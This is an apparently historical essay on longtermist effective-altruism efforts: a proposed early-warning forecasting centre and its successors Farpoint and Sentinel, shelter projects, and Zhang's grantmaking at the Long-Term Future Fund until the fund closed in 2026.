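One of Zhang's own ideas, an early-warning forecasting center, came closest to completing the project-first route. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (Zhang, 2022) describes how forecasts over a week to about three years could improve the long-term future by revealing a crisis a few weeks before everyone else noticed it and showing where to direct the response. People usually defend forecasting as a way to improve the long-term future by appealing to predictions ten or more years ahead.

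Zhang modelled the forecasting centre on hedge funds, private firms that turn large amounts of information into fairly accurate prices. The centre would turn similar information into probabilities. For pandemics, its staff would keep estimating the chance of an existentially threatening outbreak in the next month or year. Zhang tentatively defined this as an outbreak of an incurable disease that kills everyone it infects, spreads from each case to more than four others on average, and has already infected over 1,000 people. If the probability crossed a threshold chosen in advance, the centre would alert trusted decision-makers such as Open Philanthropy and keep updating its forecasts as they responded. Zhang did not propose a value for the threshold, which would determine how many false alarms the decision-makers received.

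The plan for AI was vaguer, since nobody knew which early signs to watch for. Zhang hoped researchers would work this out over the next ten years. If a forecasting organisation grew in the meantime, it could start on the right questions as soon as somebody identified them.

A mature centre would employ 50 to 1,000 people. Most would not be forecasters, just as most employees of a trading firm are not traders. They would build data pipelines, follow the news, write precise questions and deal with the people receiving the forecasts. The forecasters themselves would work in three kinds of team:

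- Cold teams would look at longer time ranges and revisit every question every 3 to 12 months.
- Signal teams would watch for changes, such as unusual numbers of pneumonia cases in one city, and tell colleagues which probabilities they affected.
- Hot teams would update the overall forecasts on that news, ideally in under 24 hours.

Zhang preferred this to a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. He thought large markets would improve on the status quo, but that markets with fewer than about 1,000 forecasters waste effort because many people do the same research separately. Few companies organise their own staff as a market. He also wanted privacy, because forecasters studying dangerous pathogens might find information that could help someone cause harm. Private forecasts would also give altruists an advantage over other people on important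 questions, and the less sensitive forecasts could still be published. But outsiders cannot easily check how accurate private forecasts have been.

One commenter objected that the post had a lot about how to organise forecasting and very little about why it would be useful. The commenter suggested that Zhang could have worked backwards to an estimate of cost-effectiveness from what the warning would let people do that they could not otherwise have done, and how much those actions would be worth. Another reader defended him for examining a single case in detail. The first commenter replied that the case was worth examining, but that Zhang had merely stated that forecasting would help.

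Zhang conceded that the title misrepresented the post, which argued from one extended hypothetical example, and he changed the title. He did not supply the missing estimate, but the post does give one example of how people might use the time. If COVID-19 had killed everyone it infected, two or three weeks' notice would have let people in EA drop other work, warn contacts in government and perhaps isolate some of the group. But Zhang's own evidence suggests that they might have wasted the notice. Many of them took the real pandemic seriously early on and bought food and masks, but did little to reduce the harm. He thought the same had happened before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

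For this reason he considered pairing the centre with a crisis response unit, whose members would mostly work very part-time until an emergency. He was also interested in adding a team to analyse publicly available intelligence, though he worried about attracting governments' attention. Placing the whole centre inside a government, probably the American one, would give it more influence, but he thought the disadvantages were greater.

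A companion post listed other uses for forecasting. Researchers could hand some questions to forecasters, and grantmakers could ask them to predict how evaluators would later judge a project. Public forecasts of existential risk might persuade outsiders to take it seriously, and tournaments could train and identify talented people. Zhang was less sure about teaching the general public to forecast. He gave it about a 60% chance of doing net good, partly because altruists might lose their advantage.

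Zhang tried the first of these uses on his own work by paying a consultancy called Sage to write forecasting questions about the main uncertainties in one of the posts. When someone later asked how it had gone, he said that Sage had written some questions but that he had never got around to reviewing them.

### Farpoint and Sentinel

The March 2022 post attracted a potential founder, a reader named Alex D, who responded enthusiastically and began meeting Zhang every week. Alex D had worked in biosecurity and on intelligence about epidemics and cyber threats, and had experience of forecasting and management. Zhang considered him close to ideal. They planned an organisation, provisionally named Farpoint, which Alex D would lead while Zhang gave occasional advice.

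In December 2022 Farpoint was still seeking funding. Zhang tentatively called it a success for founder search, but said it was at a very early stage and he did not know whether the method would work again. There is no public trace of Farpoint after that, so it seems never to have operated.

An organisation closely resembling Zhang's forecasting centre now exists, with an emergency response team added. Nuño Sempere, whose thresholds for funding existential risk work appeared in the last section, founded Sentinel with Rai Sur, a software engineer and entrepreneur. Sempere and Sur (2024), in *Sentinel Funding Memo*, describe a foresight team that monitors events and raises the alarm, and an emergency response team of reservists that acts on its warnings. They link to Zhang's post as further reading, but for the idea of emergency response they quote an article by Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit.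 One of Sentinel's advisers was a biosecurity consultant and forecaster called Alex, whose background is similar to that of Farpoint's intended leader. Nothing in either project's documents indicates that they are the same person, or that one project grew out of the other.

Sempere and Sur also tried to answer the question Zhang's commenter asked. Their reservists might alert powerful people, build websites, collect data or carry out emergency plans prepared by other organisations. Their main example was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies to find out where Californians could get COVID-19 vaccines and produced better information than the state did. This is good evidence that private citizens can be useful in a crisis, but weaker evidence that they can provide early warning, because the pandemic was already well known when vaccines became available.

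Sentinel started with $10,000 in March 2024 and received $85,000 more in July. By November 2025 it had about $700,000 towards a budget of $1.6 million, and the founders reported in *Sentinel* (2025) that they employed five part-time forecasters. That is a tenth of the smallest staff Zhang had imagined. Sentinel also publishes its forecasts, whereas Zhang wanted them kept private. Its newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year, and the founders hoped that a public reputation would give their warnings more weight in an emergency.

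Sempere wrote in his grant application *Forecasting global disasters* (2025) that Sentinel had concentrated on foresight and automated tools because funders preferred them. By November the founders had no money for emergency response, even though they thought much of their impact depended on what people did with the warnings. If the application and other fundraising failed, Sempere planned to rely on subscriptions or sell services to hedge funds, the kind of firm Zhang had taken as his model.

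The founders estimated that a fully funded Sentinel would cut existential risk by 3.5 basis points, with a range of 0.4 to 11. At a cost of $1.6 million, the central estimate works out to about $460,000 per basis point, less than 1/200 of the $100 million Zhang would have paid. Even the pessimistic end of the range, about $3.7 million per basis point, is below the price that Sempere thought funders should accept eagerly. An estimate this favorable from people raising money for their own project needs independent checking. The founders warned that it might be too optimistic, and it assumed a budget they did not have.

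Sentinel was still operating in the spring of 2026. Sempere (2026) published the year's sixteenth weekly roundup in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* on 20 April. In it, the forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year.

### Shelters

Zhang had been interested for years in civilisational shelters, refuges that would help humanity survive certain catastrophes, most obviously a pandemic that nobody can stop. In 2022 he wrote private documents outlining what a shelter project would involve, reviewed other people's plans and looked for somebody to lead it.

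He also recommended grants to two people. One, an architect in training, used the money to explore careers in EA and later helped organise SHELTER Weekend, a gathering that summer for people interested in the subject. The other, an experienced engineer whom Zhang did not name, wanted to find out whether this kind of work suited him.

But he found no team that was a very good fit for the full project. He could not tell whether the movement lacked people with the right experience, whether he had searched too briefly, or whether he was overestimating the project's difficulty. If he was overestimating it, he had turned away people who could have done it. His documents on shelters were private, while Farpoint's founder came forward after reading a public post. One case of each is weak evidence that publishing helps, but it is an easy way to look for a founder when the details are safe to share.

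By the end of the year Zhang thought a founder would have been of limited use anyway. He now expected powerful AI sooner, which left less time for a shelter to be useful, and longtermists had far less money than he had assumed. He judged that building full shelters fell below the funding bar, but that preliminary research was still worthwhile so that someone could start building quickly if that changed. Cheaper ways to help civilisation survive a disaster might also be worth funding. Zhang thought he had done a "mediocre-to-poor job" of getting such projects started, and told readers that he was unlikely to do much more on the subject.

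### Founder search after Zhang

Zhang had also wanted a general system for matching founders with projects, but little came of it in 2022. His successors tried to find founders through someone else's network. Snodin planned to present the team's proposals to a group of entrepreneurs and executives, assembled by Mike McCormick, who wanted to start longtermist projects but lacked detailed ideas. The team also considered hiring one or two "founders in residence" on contracts of 3 to 12 months to explore ideas and eventually launch one.

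A list of 20 concrete projects for reducing existential risk appeared on the EA Forum on 21 June 2023, nine days after the team narrowed its plans to AI. It linked to Zhang's 15-month-old post on the forecasting centre.

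## Deciding which grants to make

Zhang began making grants in January 2022, the month he took charge of the General Longtermism team. He joined the LTFF as a part-time guest manager while working at Rethink Priorities, and most of his early grants were for forecasting. He also became a regranter for the FTX Future Fund, which authorised him to recommend grants from its money.

As a regranter, Zhang recommended 16 grants to 10 people and groups, according to his 2022 review for Rethink Priorities. He was proud of the grants, but after FTX collapsed he thought their moral and legal status was very uncertain. He wrote that he felt "rather sorry" for unintentionally causing some large changes in people's work and lives. He tried to contact every recipient and offered practical and emotional help.

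His work for the LTFF meanwhile grew. Asya Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, listed him as a permanent manager in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). That September, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Zhang said he was at the fund "~full-time, at least temporarily". His biography at the top of the thread, posted a week earlier, still listed him as a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities. He probably stopped working there, or took leave, around then. He does not seem to have announced a leaving date, and it is unclear how long he worked full-time at the fund.

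### Why most applications get little attention

Four months after he started, Zhang published *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), crediting most of its ideas to senior grantmakers and other advisers. It explains why a conscientious grantmaker should spend little time on most applications.

The argument starts from the premise that some grants do far more good than others. Zhang quoted other grantmakers' estimates that the best tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, and that the best quarter accounted for over half of one person's impact. The grantmakers made these estimates before anyone knew how the projects would turn out.

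Grantmakers also have very little time. Everyone at the LTFF was part-time, and most had demanding jobs elsewhere. Oliver Habryka later estimated that the fund had the equivalent of around 1.5 full-time staff. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so each one got roughly three and a half hours, including discussion and follow-up.

Time spent on one application could instead go to another, or to work that produces better applications. Zhang suggested looking for talented people and persuading them to start projects, advising the strongest applicants, and finding new ways to reach people who would not otherwise apply. A grantmaker might even do more good by spending less time on grants and more on direct work.

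Zhang then asked which decisions more study could improve. Good applications should get money and bad ones should not, with or without more study, which leaves those close to the funding bar. Most of these are not very important either way, but a few might do either great good or great harm, and those are worth investigating if the investigation can settle which.

A hypothetical $50,000 grant illustrates the difference. Suppose the grantmaker knows that the project is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 times the funding bar. The worst possible mistake is to fund it at 0.9 or reject it at 1.1. Either would lose as much good as $5,000 achieves at the bar, so perfect information gains at most that much.

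Now suppose the project is equally likely to do 10 times as much good as the bar requires, or an equal amount of harm. Success is worth $500,000, or $450,000 after subtracting the grant. Failure costs $550,000, including the grant. The average result is a loss of $50,000, so without more information the grantmaker should say no. With perfect information, the grantmaker would fund the project only if it will succeed, gaining $450,000 half the time, or $225,000 on average.

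Real investigations are much less reliable. If this one is right 60% of the time, its value falls to $25,000. At 55% it is worth nothing, because even a favourable result only brings the grantmaker to break-even. Zhang thought that for the vast majority of grants, further investigation would not make the decision much clearer.

This last claim has the least evidence behind it. Zhang offered it only as his best guess, and a commenter asked whether anyone had tested it by recording first impressions of a set of grants, researching them further and counting how many decisions changed. Zhang added that a grantmaker with poor judgement would not improve much by spending longer on each grant, and would learn more from senior colleagues and careful reviews of past grants.

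*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a post addressed to a new grantmaker, recommends Zhang's post as the best thing to read on the subject. Its author calculates that moving $1 million from a project at the funding bar to one worth 10 times as much gains $9 million of value, while moving it to one worth 1.5 times as much gains $500,000. The first gain is 18 times as large, but that ratio depends on the numbers chosen and doesn't account for how much harder the better project is to find. If finding it takes more than 18 times as long, the advantage disappears. The author also warns that many of the claims in the 2026 post come from reasoning more than from experience, so it only weakly supports Zhang's view.

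The two posts differ somewhat on the value of information. The later author thinks it might be well worth spending $1 million now to resolve much of the uncertainty about a $10 million opportunity next year. This fits Zhang's exception for high-stakes cases, but a fund whose average grant was under $35,000 would rarely face such a choice.

### Fit, feedback and friendship

Zhang would not have been surprised if the LTFF immediately rejected more than half of its applications because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. When it rejected one of the others, he wrote, the usual reason was that the applicant did not seem right for the project. So if the fund had not supported some field or country, this was usually because it had not yet found a suitable applicant there, and not because it had ruled out such grants, as some outsiders had heard.

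Doubts about fit are awkward to explain, and Zhang thought rejected applicants should rarely get detailed feedback. Changing someone's plans for the better can take several conversations, and even then it seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one. A funder's quick comments can also do harm if the applicant takes them too seriously. Zhang enjoyed giving feedback, and this conclusion saddened him. But he thought the people a grant ultimately helps matter more than applicants' feelings, and that it would be wrong to sacrifice excellent grants for a vague sense of fairness. He allowed that some funders might specialise in fair and careful treatment if applicants strongly preferred it.

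Zhang's argument about feedback drew the most objections. One applicant had spent about 50 hours on four proposals, all rejected without explanation. The applicant argued that a minute of feedback might have led to a better application or to none, and that either would have saved the fund time, a benefit Zhang's argument leaves out.

Others proposed a short list of standard reasons that a grantmaker could tick. One person replied that the reasons would take little time to write but would have to be worded carefully, since applicants may get angry. Zhang noted that "personal factors" or fit would probably be the most common choice. Applicants would then learn that the fund doubted them but not why, although several commenters said they would prefer even that to silence.

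Another commenter suggested that if good grantmakers agree about the best projects, less busy people could make the same choices and have time for feedback. Zhang replied that LTFF managers did usually agree, and that funders were already recruiting more widely. But he thought the extra people could do more good by making more grants or advising the best applicants than by giving feedback. By that reasoning, feedback remains a low priority however many grantmakers there are.

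The shortage of time also made the fund slow. In September 2023 Zhang estimated that the median response time was about a month and the average about two, which he called "obviously very bad". On its website, the fund was still promising an answer within eight weeks. When a critic wrote that the LTFF could not get the basics right, Zhang thought the criticism was very fair. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, disagreed because he had seen no good evidence that comparable funders were faster. A commenter with experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months.

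Zhang faced a similar trade-off over conflicts of interest. At first he withdrew from decisions where he had even a small conflict, but the person who knows an applicant often knows the most about the project, and when that person withdraws, colleagues have to spend time catching up. He decided he would always withdraw over a romantic relationship, very probably over a shared employer or home, and probably over a close friendship. Otherwise he would disclose the relationship and take part by default. He also tried not to become too friendly with grantees, and he disliked excessive gratitude because the money was not his and he did not want a culture of patronage.

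One reader thought this too lax for work on existential risk, where it is often hard to tell whether a project helps or harms. The reader argued that it is better not to fund a project if it would get money only with the vote of the applicant's close friend. Another reader cited Zhang's critique of motivated reasoning and asked how much such conflicts distorted EA's beliefs. Zhang guessed that the effect was small compared with other distortions, but said he had no good group to compare EA with. He was more cautious in the critique, where he warned that honest people can miss their own bias.

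### What a marginal grant looked like

In 2023 the LTFF had more and better applications than before but much less money. It was also trying to become independent of Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40% of its funding and employed its chair. EA Funds announced in August that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF could use $1 million a month but expected to receive about $360,000, including the match.

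Zhang helped with the appeal and raised about $141,000 through the funding website Manifund, including $100,000 from a single donation. He warned donors there not to assume the match tripled the good they did. Open Philanthropy's contribution came out of its budget for other longtermist grants, so if those grants were as good as the LTFF's, the match added nothing.

Zhang and Parikh wrote *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) to show donors what more money would buy. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their scores, and the fund approved the application if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, when the fund raised it to 2.9 because it was short of money. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list various budgets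 would reach. He and Zhang sampled applications at each level, and Zhang combined them into fictional ones to protect the applicants.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A fictional grant that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year studying how AI models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
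| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important |

Zhang also described a typical applicant near the bar as a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted 6 to 12 months' pay for a research project. The applicant showed above-average ability and some commitment, and had a mentor who was keener on the idea than the fund was. Such an application would have narrowly passed with the bar at 2.0 and narrowly failed with it at 2.5.

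The scores cannot show whether the best grants were many times better than the marginal ones, because managers were mostly estimating whether a grant would reach the threshold and did not score the clear cases precisely. This is a sensible way to save time if Zhang's 2022 argument is right, but it left the fund without the numbers needed to check the argument's first premise.

Zhang and Parikh told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something better. One reader, a software developer, came away thinking it might be a bad idea for the fund to support his work. A later post from the Long-Term Future Fund listed promising projects it had recently turned down, such as a $25,000 request for research on a language model that plays chess. The fund's third post in the series, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, also included applications it had narrowly accepted.

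### Projects that others have turned down

New funders and rich individuals were also starting to choose longtermist projects for themselves. Zhang welcomed this, but in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) he warned them that if a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers may have already examined and rejected it, sometimes for reasons they cannot publish.

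In one of his disguised examples, an academic claimed to be proposing a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the work was common there. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier research grant, or had produced mediocre results, which was perhaps the most common reason on the list. Several donors had backed projects because they were confident that the LTFF would also fund them, but more slowly. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

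In a contrasting case, Zhang was still looking into minor worries about an applicant's history when he learned that another funder had paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true.

These cases complicate his earlier view that investigation rarely helps. A single question to the right person sometimes exposed a serious problem. Zhang picked the examples because they were interesting, so they do not show how often this happens, but they suggest that a quick enquiry can be worthwhile even when a long study is not.

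Austin, from Manifund, doubted that avoiding bad grants should be a priority, since one enormous success can outweigh many failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad longtermist grant can do much wider damage, for example by paying someone who handles dangerous information carelessly. Austin answered that this depends on how large and how common the harms are. If one project in 100 gains 1,000 units of value, four lose 100 each and the rest have no effect, funding all of them gains 600. Careful selection matters much more if two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, since funding everything then loses 1,000. Austin thought the first pattern more realistic, but neither had data on which is closer to the truth.

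The writer Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants, and Zhang said that he and others were working on one. Another commenter objected that serious misconduct deserves a public statement and that funders should judge lesser matters independently, because otherwise one person's opinion could secretly affect an applicant's chances with other funders. Zhang partly agreed. He said he would not tell another funder that a proposal had fallen below the LTFF's bar, or repeat anything he had heard in confidence, but he would pass on his conclusions about an applicant's character and expert opinions that the other funder might not think to seek.

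### The case for keeping the fund

In December 2024, Zhang made a qualitative case for the LTFF. He named four jobs that no other funder was doing together at a reasonable scale: supporting early-stage AI safety researchers outside the big laboratories, helping people move into work on existential risk, providing money independent of AI companies, and acting quickly on new or strange ideas. Most large funders would not make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, and many worried more about bad publicity than the LTFF did. When a reader asked for examples, Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund campaigns to pause AI or research on whether digital minds can have experiences.

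Zhang thought that doing these jobs properly would cost well over $1 million a year. Half of that would support about 5 to 10 people in training or changing careers, and the other half would support 2 to 5 established researchers. He called this a minimum, and perhaps too little. These figures don't measure how much good the money would do, and Zhang said a complete case would need estimates of cost-effectiveness and comparisons with other charities.

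Zhang hoped others would eventually take over from the LTFF. Structured training programmes were already serving some of the purposes of career grants, so the fund was shifting towards people in mid-career and people who already had some training. But when he joined in January 2022, he had heard serious talk of closing the fund, and most of the proposed replacements had failed early or done less than they promised. He wanted the fund to continue until robust replacements existed.

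### The fund closes

EA Funds closed the LTFF on 11 August 2026. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each.

Parikh said in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement that he and the other managers wanted to do other things that they thought would have more impact. Far more funders now supported AI safety than in 2017. Many of the unusual grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, businesses or projects close to political advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He had found himself considering only grants that the centre could comfortably handle. He accepted that this was reasonable for the centre, but he did not want to make that trade-off.

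Parikh also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He was more concerned about whether the field could notice important considerations that others had missed and act on them. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this insight, so the LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on the work they funded.

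Zhang gave similar advice in 2022, when he told grantmakers to develop a deep understanding of the world and to create projects as well as assess them. But he also urged some readers to train as grantmakers because the existing ones were so busy, and Parikh's diagnosis gives less reason to do that. The two views are compatible if evaluators are short of time but would spend most of any extra time on ordinary applications, since a fund could then still gain more from one good idea than from another evaluator.

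The LTFF's managers continued to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started. Its evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants. The other quarter went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as a seed grant of about $1 million, which implies the LTFF had roughly $4 million left before the split.

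EA Funds gave the new fund a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. It had some reason to do so, since the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers and had admitted, when advertising for a full-time chair, that this made it less reliable. Lundin's team thinks the scarce resource is organisations able to use the money that AI wealth will bring, and founders to start them. Zhang's team believed something similar when it went looking for founders in 2022.

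The new fund accepts applications at any time and usually gives less than $150,000. It meets much but not all of Zhang's condition for letting the LTFF end, because for now it supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, has not yet evaluated the fund.

Some of the LTFF's managers still make grants, through Lightcone Commons or another fund for AI risk. Parikh named himself and Habryka as participants in the Commons' first round. He didn't name Zhang, who has probably stopped making grants.
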